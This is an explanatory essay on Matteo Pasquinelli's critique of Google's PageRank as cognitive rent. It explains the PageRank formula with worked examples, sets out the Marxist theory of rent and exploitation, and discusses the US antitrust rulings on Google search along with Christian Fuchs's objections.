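# Matteo Pasquinelli's essay on Google's PageRank as rentier of the common intellect

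## The essay and the debate it entered

*Google's PageRank Algorithm* (2009), subtitled *A Diagram of Cognitive Capitalism and the Rentier of the Common Intellect*, is an essay by the Italian media theorist Matteo Pasquinelli on the sources of Google's power and income. PageRank is Google's original algorithm for scoring web pages by the number and the scores of the pages that link to them. Pasquinelli traces the company's monopoly to this algorithm. He uses the term "common intellect" for the knowledge and judgement that people on the web produce together. He argues that PageRank turns this shared product into a private scale of value, from which Google draws income much as a landlord collects rent.

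Pasquinelli, born in 1974, was a writer and editor on internet culture and politics in 2009. The *Society of the Query Reader* lists him as co-editor of *C'Lick Me: A Netporn Studies Reader* (2007), and his book *Animal Spirits: A Bestiary of the Commons* came out the year before the essay. He now teaches philosophy of science at Ca' Foscari University of Venice.

### The volume and the translations

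The essay first appeared in *Deep Search: The Politics of Search beyond Google*, a collection edited by Konrad Becker and Felix Stalder of the World-Information Institute in Vienna. The book grew out of a one-day conference there on 8 November 2008. In *Deep Search*, his announcement of the event, Becker (2008) wrote that search tools "imbed political philosophy in seemingly neutral code". Pasquinelli was not among the announced speakers. Studienverlag published the collection in 2009 in English and German editions, which Stalder (2009) describes as separate books, each with original and translated texts.

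Becker and Stalder wanted to look beyond Google as a company. In their introduction, much of which is reproduced on the P2P Foundation's *Deep Search* page, they complain that people can hardly tell the general problem of search from the practices of one firm. They ask who decides what counts as significant when a machine does the sorting, and they insist that the order of a results page is neither natural nor arbitrary. They add that Google had become an advertising company, earning 98% of its revenue from ads. The fourteen essays after the introduction are grouped under the headings Histories, Liberties, Power and Visibility. Pasquinelli's takes up about eleven pages of the Power section, according to the book's contents list (Becker and Stalder, 2009). It follows Bernhard Rieder's proposal to give outsiders access to search engines' indexes so they could rank the same pages by other methods.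 The editors describe the step from Rieder to Pasquinelli as one from a liberal to a more radical perspective.

The official launch took place at the Society of the Query conference in Amsterdam, as de Vries Hoogerwerff (2009), in *Book Launch*, announced. Pasquinelli presented the essay there on 13 November 2009. On his own website Pasquinelli lists five translations:

| Language | Year | Place of publication | Title in English |
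|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2009 | German edition of *Deep Search* | Google's PageRank: Diagram of Cognitive Capitalism and Rentier of Common Knowledge |
| Italian | 2009 | *Sociologia del lavoro*, edited by F. Chicchi and G. Roggero | Google's PageRank Algorithm: Diagram of Cognitive Capitalism and Rentier of the Common Intellect |
| Japanese | 2011 | *Gendai-Shiso*, January issue | Google's PageRank Algorithm: The Diagram of Cognitive Capitalism and the Parasite ("rentier") of the Common Intellect |
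| Portuguese | 2012 | Uninomade Brazil | Google's PageRank Algorithm: A Diagram of Cognitive Capitalism and of the Exploitation of General Social Intelligence |
| French | 2014 | *L'économie de l'attention*, edited by Yves Citton | Google PageRank: A Machine for Valorising and Exploiting Attention |

### Three claims

Pasquinelli starts from the claim that the value in Google's rankings comes from the people who make links on the web. Each link is a small judgement on the page it points to, and PageRank combines a vast number of these judgements, which Google neither made nor paid for. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Matteo Pasquinelli* (2009), a report of the Amsterdam talk, uses the phrase "click workers" for the people who add this network value, meaning the value a thing has through its links to other things. Members of the audience objected that only people who publish on the web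 make links, a much smaller group than the phrase "common intellect" suggests.

Google accumulates this value, and Pasquinelli calls the resulting income cognitive rent, meaning rent drawn from knowledge or from the spaces in which people produce and find it. The company owns few of the pages in its index, but it owns the index and the ranking through which people reach them, and it sells advertising there. Becker and Stalder emphasise in their introduction that cognitive rent no longer requires intellectual property. Google can earn from material that its makers give away.

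On this view, a political response has to reverse the chain and return the value to those who produced it. Stricter privacy rules would leave the chain as it is. Pasquinelli was much less definite about how to do this. In Amsterdam he floated an index of the web that volunteers would make by hand, an open PageRank algorithm and a "trust rank", and the Institute of Network Cultures recorded the question as still open. Tyler Handley later took it up in *P2P search as an alternative to Google*, looking to decentralised search as a way to recapture network value.

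### The Marxist vocabulary

All of this assumes a particular reading of Marx. In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx used the phrase "general intellect" for social knowledge that has become a force of production. He was thinking of factory machines, whose output depends more on the science and engineering behind their design than on the hours any one worker puts in.

Italian Marxists developed the idea of the general intellect further. Social Text's *We, the Multitude*, an essay on the philosopher Paolo Virno, describes workerism, or *operaismo*, as a heretical wing of the labour movement that rethought Marxism in the light of the strikes and sabotage of the 1960s and 1970s. Post-operaismo grew out of it and puts knowledge and cooperation at the centre of production. Its best-known figures are Antonio Negri, Virno, Christian Marazzi and Carlo Vercellone. Virno argues, against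 Marx, that much of the general intellect can never go into machines, because it exists only while people talk, improvise and coordinate with one another. Links fit this distinction awkwardly, because a link is a living judgement when somebody makes it but becomes machine input as soon as Google has copied it.

Cognitive capitalism is the thesis that capital now profits mainly from knowledge, communication and cooperation. The French economist Yann Moulier Boutang, who also spoke in Amsterdam, explains it with bees. Their honey has a price, but the pollination they carry out while gathering nectar is worth far more, and nobody pays for it. Other Marxists, including George Caffentzis, have replied that much profit still comes from mines, farms and assembly lines. Pasquinelli assumes the thesis in the essay without arguing for it, and offers PageRank as its diagram, an abstract scheme of how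 this form of production works.

The economic terms are older. In Marx, surplus value is the value workers produce beyond what they are paid. If a worker needs five hours to produce the equivalent of a day's wage and works eight, the other three hours yield surplus value for the employer. Rent and profit are two forms in which people other than the worker receive it.

Suppose a tenant farmer sells a harvest for £100, having spent £70 on seed and wages and £20 on the lease of the field. The remaining £10 is profit, which the farmer earns by putting up capital and organising the work. The £20 is rent, which the landowner receives for owning a field the farmer needs, even without ever visiting the farm. If the county builds a road past the field, the next lease may well cost more, though the landowner did not build the road. Marx would trace both the profit and the rent to the unpaid labour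 of the farm workers.

Pasquinelli puts Google in the landowner's position, but the titles of the Portuguese and French translations replace "rentier" with "exploitation", which in Marx's sense happens between the farmer and the hired hands. The difference is substantive, since Vercellone's theory of rent favours the landlord reading, while Fuchs (2011) stresses the work that Google's employees and users do.

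### The Panopticon and free culture

Criticism of search engines was about a decade old by then. *Defining Algorithmic Ideology*, a later survey by Astrid Mager, dates the questioning of ranking algorithms to Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum in 2000. In his abstract, Pasquinelli describes the "dominant critique" of Google as built on the Panopticon and on "Big Brother" worries about privacy, censorship and the monitoring of data. He proposes a political economy of PageRank in its place.

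The Panopticon is a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. Its cells form a ring around a central tower, from which a guard can see into every cell. The prisoners cannot tell when the guard is looking, so they have to behave as if he always is. Michel Foucault, in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), treated the building as the diagram of a kind of power that also operates in schools, hospitals and workplaces. Under this power, people who expect to be watched end up supervising themselves. Pasquinelli's subtitle takes the word "diagram" from this tradition.

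Michael Zimmer, an American scholar of media and privacy, applied the model to Google at length in *The Gaze of the Perfect Search Engine* (Zimmer, 2008), published in a volume that Spink and Zimmer (2008) edited. He called Google an infrastructure of "dataveillance", a word the computer scientist Roger Clarke had introduced in 1988 for the systematic monitoring of people through their data. Google's server logs recorded each search with its time, the searcher's network address and browser, and the number of a cookie, a small file that lets a site recognise the same browser on later visits. User accounts then tied searches to mail, calendars and other services. When asked, Google confirmed that it could list, by network address or cookie, everyone who had searched for a given term.

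To show what such records contain, Zimmer cited AOL's 2006 release of more than 20 million search queries from 658,000 users. AOL had removed the names, but reporters still identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Zimmer concluded that trying to build a search engine that can infer what each person means threatens the freedom to explore ideas unobserved. In a companion article, *Privacy on Planet Google* (2008), he described the exchange of personal data for convenient services as a Faustian bargain.

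The prison analogy has a weakness that is unrelated to Marxism. Bentham's inmates know about the tower, but *The Second Index* (Stalder and Mayer, 2009), an essay in the same collection as Pasquinelli's, reports that surveys found most users did not know how much Google collected. It adds that people who are unaware of a watcher have little reason to discipline themselves. Stalder and Mayer thought that "social sorting" better described what was new, meaning that the search engine assigns people to groups and treats the groups differently.

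Pasquinelli's other opponents were admirers of online cooperation. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler, in *The Wealth of Networks* (2006), described how volunteers produce software and encyclopedias without prices or managers to direct them. He counted Google's ranking among his examples because it draws on the uncoordinated judgements of people who make links. Lawrence Lessig, in *Free Culture* (2004), defended the freedom to build on earlier work against media companies that used copyright to restrict it. Pasquinelli complains that they praise the cooperation without asking who profits from it. Free material does nothing to weaken a company that makes its money by indexing it, and may well help, since Google can copy and rank an open page more easily than a restricted one. This is a little hard on Benkler, who did discuss firms that build businesses around free software, such as IBM, though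 he saw their success as good news for the volunteers' way of working.

### Does the reversal work?

Pasquinelli wants to explain the control that Zimmer sees exercised from above, as in the Panopticon, by the value he himself sees produced from below. He models this reversal on Virno's treatment of Foucault.

Virno argues that an employer buys labour power, Marx's term for the capacity to work, before the employee has done anything. Because this capacity cannot be separated from the person who has it, the employer acquires an interest in a living body, including its health, habits and readiness to learn or to move. Governments develop the same interest. Foucault had used the word "biopolitics" for the management of the life of populations. Virno regards biopolitics as an effect of the trade in labour power, so he thinks an analysis should start with that trade rather than with the techniques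 of control. Pasquinelli applies the same reasoning to Google, arguing that the company watches people because they produce something it can use.

PageRank's design strongly supports Pasquinelli's argument. The algorithm ranks pages using public links and needs no information about the person searching. Google could therefore have built a better search engine than its rivals, and attracted a huge audience, without keeping a file on anybody. The logs and cookies Zimmer describes do not explain why people first came to Google.

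The analogy with Virno is looser than it looks, however. Virno argues that employers have a stake in workers' lives because they buy their labour power. People who make links sell Google nothing and sign no contract with it. Google does have a stake in their continuing to link and click, which may be enough to explain why it studies them, but that is a weaker premise than Virno's, and Pasquinelli would need to argue for it separately. Surveillance can also be important even if its cause is economic. Virno traced biopolitics to an economic cause without suggesting that it was unimportant. Foucault himself connected the spread of discipline with the growth of capitalist production in *Discipline and Punish*, so the contrast between a critique of power and a critique of value is partly of Pasquinelli's making.

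Advertising poses a larger difficulty. Stalder and Mayer distinguish Google's index of the world's information, which rests on links that other people made in public, from its index of users, which it compiles privately from logs, cookies and accounts. Advertisers pay to reach particular people and have little interest in the structure of the web. If 98% of Google's revenue came from advertisers, then the user records were part of the business that produced the supposed rent, and one cannot treat them as a by-product of PageRank. Some writers on surveillance had already connected Google's revenue to its data on users. In *Searching Ethics*, published in the same volume as Zimmer's chapter, Hinman (2008) called the advertiser the search engine's real customer and explained Google's offer of a free wireless network for San Francisco by the value of the data it would bring in.

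Google's control also extends to the people who make the links. Theo Röhle, whose essay opens the Power section of *Deep Search*, examined how Google uses rewards and punishments to keep website owners within its rules. He was a subtler Foucauldian than those Pasquinelli had in mind. In his conference talk, summarised in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Report of Deep Search* (2008), he warned against giving power a face and held that it has no fixed source. If site owners build their pages to suit the ranking, Google has already shaped what comes "from below", and neither production nor control comes first.

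Pasquinelli has good grounds for saying that surveillance needs an economic explanation, but much weaker ones for making it secondary. In *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, Shoshana Zuboff (2018) later gave an economic explanation that puts surveillance at the centre and presents Google as the pioneer of "surveillance capitalism". Her "behavioral surplus" is user data that a company does not need for improving its service and turns into predictions for advertisers. Her raw material is what people do while searching, whereas Pasquinelli's is the links they had already made. Zuboff has the better case about what advertisers were paying for, since a page's PageRank mattered to them only because it had helped bring the searcher to Google.

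## Network value: what PageRank measures and who produces it

Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed PageRank as graduate students at Stanford University and described it in print in 1998. Search engines at the time mainly matched the words of a query to the words on a page, which produced thousands of matches and no good way of ordering them. PageRank gives every page a score before anyone has typed a query, and it calculates the score from links alone. For a page i, the formula is

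PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(j)/L(j)

N is the number of pages, and the sum runs over every page j that links to i. L(j) is the number of links on page j, so each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor d is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineers choose, and Google usually gave it as 0.85. Since every score depends on other scores, the computer starts by giving all pages the same score, applies the formula to each page, and repeats this until the scores barely change.

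Brin and Page explained the formula with a "random surfer", whom Jones discusses at length in *Creating Networks Through Search*. The surfer starts on a random page and keeps clicking on links, never going back, but eventually gets bored and starts again on another random page. At each step, the surfer follows a link with probability d or jumps elsewhere with probability 1 − d. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run. With d at 0.85, the surfer follows between five and six links on average before jumping.

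In an example web of six pages, W1 and W2 each link to H and Y, W3 links to H, H links to X, and X and Y both link to H.

| Page | Incoming links | Score at d = 0.85 | Score at d = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1, W2, W3 | 0 | 0.025 each | 0.142 each |
| Y | 2 | 0.046 | 0.163 |
| X | 1 | 0.417 | 0.177 |
| H | 5 | 0.461 | 0.235 |

At d = 0.85, the three W pages have the minimum score, 0.15/6 = 0.025, because nothing links to them. Y receives half of W1's score and half of W2's, which gives 0.025 + 0.85 × (0.0125 + 0.0125), or about 0.046. Only H links to X, but H has the highest score and links to nothing else. X therefore gets 0.025 + 0.85 × 0.461, or about 0.417, nine times as much as Y from half as many links. At d = 0.15, the surfer jumps to a random page 85% of the time, and X scores only slightly higher than Y.

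H and X also link to each other. If d were 1, a surfer who reached H could never leave the pair, and the other four pages would all score zero. Page and Brin called such a trap a rank sink, and they used damping to let the surfer escape it.

### From links to value

If each link is a judgement, PageRank adds up the judgements of the whole web. Pasquinelli regards the sum as a new kind of value and argues that Google has a monopoly on producing it because Google's ranking computes the sum.

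He calls this network value and sets it beside the two kinds of value that Marx distinguished in a commodity. Use value is what a thing is good for, and exchange value is what it trades for. A free online manual has no price, but it has use value for its readers and, if thousands of pages link to it, high network value.

Network value differs from value under Metcalfe's law, which holds that a communications network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users. The law is based on the number of pairs that n users can form, n(n − 1)/2, so six telephones allow 15 connections and twelve allow 66. It values the network as a whole and counts every possible connection equally, whereas network value belongs to a single page and depends on the links people have actually made, some of which count far more than others.

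PageRank is an awkward measure of network value, however. The six scores in the table add up to 1, and would still do so if everyone doubled the number of links they made. One page can gain only if others lose. The scores indicate how attention is likely to be distributed, but not whether people have produced more value this year than last. When Pasquinelli writes that Google accumulates network value, he needs another measure, such as traffic or advertising income.

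Pasquinelli also borrows from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. For Marx, a machine gradually passes its own value on to the product as it wears out, and only living labour adds more than it costs. Deleuze and Guattari argued in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) that automated production also yields a "machinic surplus value", which comes from the machinery and the knowledge built into it. Pasquinelli adapted this into a "network surplus-value" in Amsterdam, as the Institute of Network Cultures recorded. He later drew on the same book's idea of "recording machines", which cut into a flow of activity and attach numbers to it so that someone can draw a surplus from it. PageRank fits this description quite well, since people write and link for their own reasons and the algorithm turns their activity into scores.

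*The Number of the Collective Beast* (Pasquinelli 2014) argues that measuring systems such as PageRank "do not invent anything new" and only map relations that already exist. If so, the people who make links produce all of the value, and the word "machinic" adds little. If the calculation itself adds value, Google's engineers are also among the producers. The PageRank essay's title, which describes Google as a rentier of the common intellect, requires the first reading, while the borrowed term "machinic" suggests the second.

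### Is every link a judgement?

Many links are not judgements of the page they point to. For example, a designer who adds a home page link to the footer template of a site with ten thousand pages creates ten thousand links with one decision about navigation.

Paid links are a greater problem. Suppose the owner of Y pays the owner of H for a link. H now divides its score between X and Y. At d = 0.85, Y rises from 0.046 to 0.242 and X falls from 0.417 to 0.221. H loses nothing by the sale. According to Jones, Page and his co-authors saw in 1998 that people might buy links, but they expected the cost to limit the practice.

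An easier method is a link farm, a set of pages that exist only to link to other pages. If the owner of Y instead sets up ten empty pages that link only to Y, Y's score roughly doubles, to 0.097, even though nobody has judged the page. Each new page has its own minimum score and passes most of it to Y.

Other links express disapproval. Jones recalls an online sunglasses seller who deliberately mistreated customers because he had noticed that angry reviews linking to his shop raised its position on Google. He also mentions "Google bombs", in which groups used links to make a chosen page the top result for a phrase. For a time, a search for "miserable failure" led to George W. Bush's official biography. Google changed other parts of its ranking to deal with hostile reviews, but the PageRank formula has no term for disapproval.

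Even sincere links are rarely independent of one another. People tend to link to pages that already have many links, partly because those are the pages they come across. Jones concludes that PageRank finds the hubs of a network, which may or may not be its best pages. A search engine that sends people to the hubs makes those people more likely to link there too.

Pasquinelli could reply that a link's value does not depend on sincerity. A bought link directs attention just as an honest one does, and market prices do not measure anyone's wisdom either. Network value would then still describe what Google computes, but the scores would reflect money and tactics as well as the common intellect, which Pasquinelli relies on to identify whom Google has taken the value from.

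The PageRank formula leaves out people who search but never publish, so the objection raised in Amsterdam about who makes links is correct for PageRank. According to the Institute of Network Cultures' report of the talk, every search feeds data into the algorithm. This is wrong for the formula, but much closer to the truth for the search engine as a whole. Others in the audience doubted that PageRank was so central, since human evaluators also took part in ranking, and cited material that the Dutch search specialist Henk van Ess had posted on his website.

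### Rieder and the older formulas

Pasquinelli presents PageRank as the first formula to calculate the value of each node in a large network. In *What is in PageRank?* (2012), the media scholar Bernhard Rieder traces the formula back to the sociometry of the 1930s, when the psychiatrist Jacob Moreno asked members of small groups whom they liked or admired most, then drew the members as points and their choices as lines.

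Moreno's followers measured a person's status by counting how many others chose them. In 1953 the statistician Leo Katz objected that such popularity contests failed to "pick out the real leaders". His own index took account of "who chooses as well as how many choose". It followed chains of choices through the group and gave longer chains less weight, using a factor much like PageRank's damping factor, d.

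Researchers studying scientific citations reached a similar idea separately. The usual measure of a journal, Eugene Garfield's impact factor, divides the citations to its recent articles by the number of those articles. In 1976, Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin objected that this counts citations from obscure and prestigious journals equally. Their measure weights each citation by the standing of the journal it comes from and corrects for the number of references that journal gives out. Rieder observes that adding a damping factor to this measure essentially produces PageRank.

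The claim to be first is therefore wrong. Page cited Katz's paper in both PageRank patents. Pasquinelli knew that academic citation was the model, and in his 2014 paper he dates citation ranking to German universities at the end of the nineteenth century, but gives no source. The earliest case Rieder gives is from 1927, when two chemists counted citations to help college libraries choose journals.

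A narrower claim about how Google used the calculation still holds. A researcher could use Katz's index to learn about a small group, and a funding agency that used Pinski and Narin's measure could still overrule it. Google applied the calculation automatically to the whole web and used it to decide what people would see. Rieder calls this a move from description to prescription, and notes that Google's users can't change the ranking principle or its settings.

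The comparison with HITS raises a different problem for Pasquinelli because the same links can yield many scales of value. The single scale on which he builds network value was therefore a design choice. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist, devised HITS at almost the same time as PageRank and for the same purpose. HITS first collects pages that match a query, then uses the links among them to give each page two scores, one as an authority and one as a hub that points to good authorities. A page can thus rank high for one query and low for another. PageRank's single scale had the advantage of needing less computation, since Google could calculate it about once a month, while HITS requires a new calculation for each search.

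The damping factor, d, is another choice. Rieder generated a random network and recalculated PageRank with different values of d. A page with a single incoming link ranked well at d = 0.85 but dropped as d decreased, while a page with six incoming links rose to the top. He reads a high d as a conservative theory of power, in which success comes from the patronage of those who already have it. At a low d, the web is more like a democracy with one vote per person. The comparison is slightly inexact because each page splits its vote among its links. In the six-page web, Y gets two half votes and X gets one whole vote, which explains why they score almost the same at d = 0.15. Google had practical reasons for the high setting. A high d requires a slower, more intensive calculation, but spammers then find it harder to move a page up by adding links nearby.

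Rieder calls the assumption behind all these measures the "innocence of the link". Ranking people, journals or pages by who points to whom is justifiable only if those who point are not trying to influence the ranking. PageRank yields a meritocracy if links are disinterested, but maps a plutocracy if money governs them. Although Pasquinelli criticizes Google, he accepts the same assumption without question, since his common intellect also consists of honest links.

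The same history gives more support to his claim that PageRank is the diagram of cognitive capitalism. A diagram in Foucault's sense should appear in many places, as the Panopticon's does, and a formula that sociologists, librarians and funding agencies had already used meets that condition better than a Stanford invention would. Pasquinelli moved in this direction in 2014, when he grouped Google with university rankings, the art world and credit rating agencies, all of which he sees as machines for measuring value that others produce. But the scheme then looks too general. Moreno collected his data at a reform school for girls in the 1930s, well before anyone dates the start of cognitive capitalism, and Pasquinelli admits that the art world has no formula, only reputation and personal contacts.

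### What Google's monopoly rests on

Pasquinelli also traces Google's monopoly to PageRank, which Fuchs calls technological determinism. For years, outsiders could hardly check this claim. Rieder (2020) wrote in *Engines of Order* that the makeup of Google's ranking might be "unknowable" for practical, commercial and legal reasons, even though PageRank itself was open to anyone. An antitrust case has since made much of that makeup public. The US Department of Justice and eleven states sued Google in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

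The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies supports Pasquinelli's account of Google's beginnings. It describes PageRank as a key early innovation that separated Google from its competitors. It also says the algorithm is now "widely known", which makes PageRank a poor explanation of why rivals cannot catch up.

PageRank plays a modest part in Google's current ranking. The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a set of notes that became an exhibit in the case, describes PageRank as "a single signal relating to distance from a known good source", which feeds into a broader score for a page's quality. Kim, a long-serving engineer, considered that score "hugely important even today". Links also affect the ranking in another way, because Google judges a page's relevance to a query from three basic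 signals: the links pointing to it, the words on it, and how long earlier users stayed there before returning to the results.

Measuring a page's distance from a known good source sounds like TrustRank, a method published in 2004 in which people pick a set of reliable pages by hand and trust then spreads outwards along the links. The 1998 PageRank formula does not measure this distance. If Google does something similar to TrustRank, whoever picks the starting pages has more influence than people who only add links.

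Much of the evidence in court concerned clicks. Google's Navboost system records which results people choose for which queries, and Google trains it on 13 months of data. The US District Court for the District of Columbia noted that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would need more than 17 years to collect as much. RankEmbed, a ranking model especially useful for rare queries, learns from search logs and from scores that human raters give to results, so the doubters in Amsterdam were right about the raters.

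Clicks suit Pasquinelli's theory better than links do. They come from everyone who searches, including people who have never published a page, so "common intellect" is a less exaggerated name for their source. Any company with enough computers can crawl the web and count its links, but only Google sees what people do with its search results. His claim that Google monopolises the production of network value is therefore much stronger for clicks, which he largely left out, than for the links he wrote about, where it is weak.

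The clicks in turn depend on contracts. For more than a decade, Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers billions of dollars to make it the default search engine. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that these agreements deprived rivals of the queries they needed to improve and discouraged others from entering the market. On mobile devices, Google handled 94.9% of queries and Bing 1.3%. When Pasquinelli wrote his essay, Google was already sharing advertising revenue with Apple and Mozilla in return for default placement.

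It is uncertain how much the data matters without the defaults. The judge cites a study by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, which estimated that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing's results that people click on from 23.5% to 24.8% and shift the market by only about one percent. The study covered desktop computers, where Bing's quality was already comparable, and the judge thought the effect might be larger on phones. Still, the study suggests that habit and default settings keep many people on Google whatever the quality of the ranking.

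The judge ordered Google to share some of its index and click data with qualified competitors. He exempted the quality score, to which PageRank contributes, because Google builds it largely from sources other than user data and so did not gain it through the contracts. He also allowed Google to keep paying for default placement, as long as the agreements are not exclusive.

Both sides have appealed. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that the states want a ban on the payments, since Google could otherwise use the proceeds of its past conduct to buy future defaults. Google argues that it competed on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). It thus attributes its dominance to the search engine itself, which is closer to Pasquinelli's explanation than to the judge's. The Justice Department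 and Google have jointly asked for oral arguments as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

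## Cognitive rent: whether Google's income is rent or profit from labour

Pasquinelli's concept of cognitive rent treats the knowledge and judgement that people have put into pages and links as the landlord's land. It has its roots in a broader thesis about capitalism, which Vercellone sets out in *The new articulation of wages, rent and profit in cognitive capitalism*. He argues that rent is returning in many forms and that no fixed line separates it from profit. A nineteenth-century factory owner could justify his profit on the grounds that he bought the machines, divided up the work and supervised it. Marx noticed that joint-stock companies were separating this function from ownership, since hired managers ran the business while shareholders simply received dividends. Vercellone extends this point to production that depends mainly on knowledge, where workers organise much of their cooperation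 themselves. The owners are left with the power to charge for access to the result, so their profit becomes rent.

That power usually requires scarcity. In a passage that Fuchs quotes in *The Digital Labour Theory of Value and Karl Marx*, Vercellone attributes rent to forms of property that create scarcity and raise prices, and names intellectual property as the main case today. A patent, for example, lets a drug company sell a pill for far more than it costs to make. Pasquinelli's rentier, by contrast, needs no copyright and gains from abundance, because the more people publish, the more they need a ranking. At a conference in Vienna in 2010, he described Google and Apple as companies that happily profit from free culture and illegal file sharing, according to the Institute of Network Cultures' *Panel 3*.

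However, Google uses intellectual property to protect its own technology. Stanford University owned the original PageRank patent and licensed it to Google in return for shares, which Stanford later sold for about $336 million. Bilić (2018), in *A Critique of the Political Economy of Algorithms*, counted 15,073 patents under Google's name in July 2017 and considers them essential to its monopoly. Pasquinelli's claim is right about the content of the web but doubtful about the technology that ranks it.

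### How the money reaches Google

Suppose a retired baker keeps a free website about bread, with a link to a page on building clay ovens. A reader searches for "bread oven". Google puts the clay oven page near the top of the results, partly because of the baker's link. It also shows advertisements from two firms that sell ovens. The reader clicks on one of the advertisements, and the firm that placed it pays Google.

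Good search results attract users, who in turn attract advertisers. *Towards a Fairer Digital Marketing Model* (2022) attributes the high prices of Google's advertising space to the search engine's reach, and puts search at 63% of the company's revenue. Google sells this space through AdWords, now called Google Ads, which runs an auction when someone searches.

In a simplified auction, firm A bids $2 per click, and Google expects 5% of searchers to click on A's ad. Firm B bids $3, but Google expects only 2% to click on B's. Google multiplies each bid by the expected click rate, which gives $0.10 for A and $0.06 for B, so A wins the top place despite its lower bid. A pays the lowest price per click that would match B's $0.06, which is $0.06/0.05, or $1.20.

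Through a second programme, AdSense, Google places advertisements on other people's sites and shares the income with the owners. In 2010 it disclosed that they received 68% of what advertisers paid for ads beside their content. If the baker joins, he earns money for the space on his pages, but still nothing for his link.

Google's ad auction doesn't use PageRank. The price of a click depends on competing bids and on how often people click the ad. Advertisers pay far more for a click from someone looking for a mortgage than from someone looking for a poem, however many links the pages in the results have. The weakest step in Pasquinelli's argument is the move from network value to advertising income, because he doesn't show how the first determines the size of the second.

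### Differential rent

Pasquinelli suggests that PageRank produces a differential rent, but he does not develop the idea. Marx took the concept from the economist David Ricardo. Suppose three fields cost £100 each to farm, including a normal profit for the farmer, and yield 150, 125 and 100 sacks of wheat. If buyers need all the wheat, the price has to be at least £1 a sack, or nobody would farm the worst field. At that price, the best field brings in £150, and farmers compete for it until the lease costs £50. The middle field leases for £25 and the worst for nothing. These payments are differential rent, and they go to the landowners because nobody can make another field as good.

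To apply this to the web, we can treat pages as fields. Of two equally good pages about ovens, one may have a much higher score and get more visitors for the same work. The page's owner gets this benefit, since Google does not charge for a place in its unpaid results. *On the economy of web links*, an early simulation of trade in links, describes webmasters as willing to pay to raise their PageRank. Any differential rent here therefore goes to the people who sell links.

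Advertising positions fit the idea of rent better. The top position draws more clicks than the one below it, so advertisers bid up its price, and Google keeps the money. However, the difference in clicks comes from where people look on a screen, and it would exist with any ranking that attracted them.

If two search engines spend the same amount on crawling the web but one attracts many more searches, that one earns more from the same outlay. On Marx's account, whether the extra profit is rent depends on whether competitors can copy the advantage. A manufacturer with a better machine makes an extra profit only until the others buy the same machine, whereas a landowner's advantage lasts. Sasaki, in a commentary on digital platforms, similarly defines rent as surplus profit from monopolising means that capital cannot produce. By this test, PageRank gave Google a temporary extra profit, because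 other engineers could build something like it. Google's record of past clicks and its default position on phones are much harder to reproduce, so the income they bring is more plausibly differential rent.

Google also pays rent to Apple. Apple can demand a share of the search income for making Google the default search engine on the iPhone, because it controls a position that Google cannot build for itself.

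### Fuchs's objections

Christian Fuchs, an Austrian media scholar, agreed in 2011 that a political economy of Google was needed, but he rejected the concept of rent. He accused Pasquinelli of technological determinism, relying on Marx's view that only living labour creates value, so an algorithm cannot.

Pasquinelli gives him grounds for this reading by writing that Google produces value through PageRank. But he also writes that Google captures living labour and "transforms the common intellect into network value". Bilić quotes these words with approval and adds that the machine does not produce surplus value. If Pasquinelli means capture, the objection fails. Marx's example of differential rent is a factory that runs on a waterfall while its competitors use steam. The waterfall creates no value, but its owner can still charge for the savings it makes possible.

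Fuchs also argued that rent belongs to land, citing Marx's "trinity formula", which matches profit with capital, rent with land and wages with labour. This is weak support, because Marx discussed the formula to criticise economists who thought the three incomes had independent sources. *The Internet of Landlords*, by Sadowski, deliberately extends the theory of rent to platforms and data. Marx's waterfall example suggests that rent depends on whether someone can monopolise a condition of production that others can't reproduce, of which soil is only the most familiar case.

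Fuchs's most serious objection is that calling Google's income "rent" implies that Google does not exploit its users. If Google is only a landlord, it takes a share of what others have extracted from workers, and its users are not its workers. Fuchs thinks Google does exploit them, and he builds on the Canadian media economist Dallas Smythe, who argued that television audiences work for advertisers by watching. Google's users also produce content and data, so Fuchs calls them "prosumers" and says that Google sells them and their data as a commodity. People who publish web pages give Google something to index, people who search give it information about what they want, and neither group receives a wage.

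Fuchs derives "infinite exploitation" from this. Marx's rate of exploitation is surplus value divided by wages, and users' wages are zero. But Google also pays employees. If their wages are $40 and the total surplus value is $60, the rate for employees and users together is 1.5, however many unpaid users Fuchs includes. The rate becomes infinite only if he considers users alone, and then he has to say how much of the $60 they produced.

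Fuchs's later chapter sets the average value of an advertising space on Facebook equal to the minutes a group of users spends on the site, divided by the number of targeted ads they see. With 600 minutes and 300 ads, each ad is worth two minutes. Advertisers, however, pay much more for some minutes than for others. Fuchs can reply that Marx allowed prices to differ from values, but then Fuchs's theory explains the size of Google's income no better than Pasquinelli's does. *Value and Productive Labour in the Era of Digital Technologies*, a review of the debate, argues that Fuchs's premises make all human activity under capitalism exploited labour.

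Pasquinelli holds that rent can involve exploitation. In Vienna he compared Google with the feudal rentier, and feudal rent could be a direct form of exploitation. A serf who had to work three days a week on the lord's land gave the lord his surplus labour with no capitalist farmer in between. The comparison fails for the baker, because he keeps his website and would probably have made the link even if Google had never existed.

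### Does a landlord need constant activity?

In the same chapter, Fuchs argues that the owner of a lake or a painting can rent it out without anybody working on it, while Facebook would earn nothing if its users stayed away. He also replies to Vercellone that rent comes out of profits or wages that already exist, so profit cannot turn into rent. Finally, he distinguishes advertisers from tenants. A tenant business uses a rented building to produce something, whereas advertising helps a company sell what it has already produced. A tenant also cannot resell a flat, but an agency can buy advertising space on Facebook and resell it.

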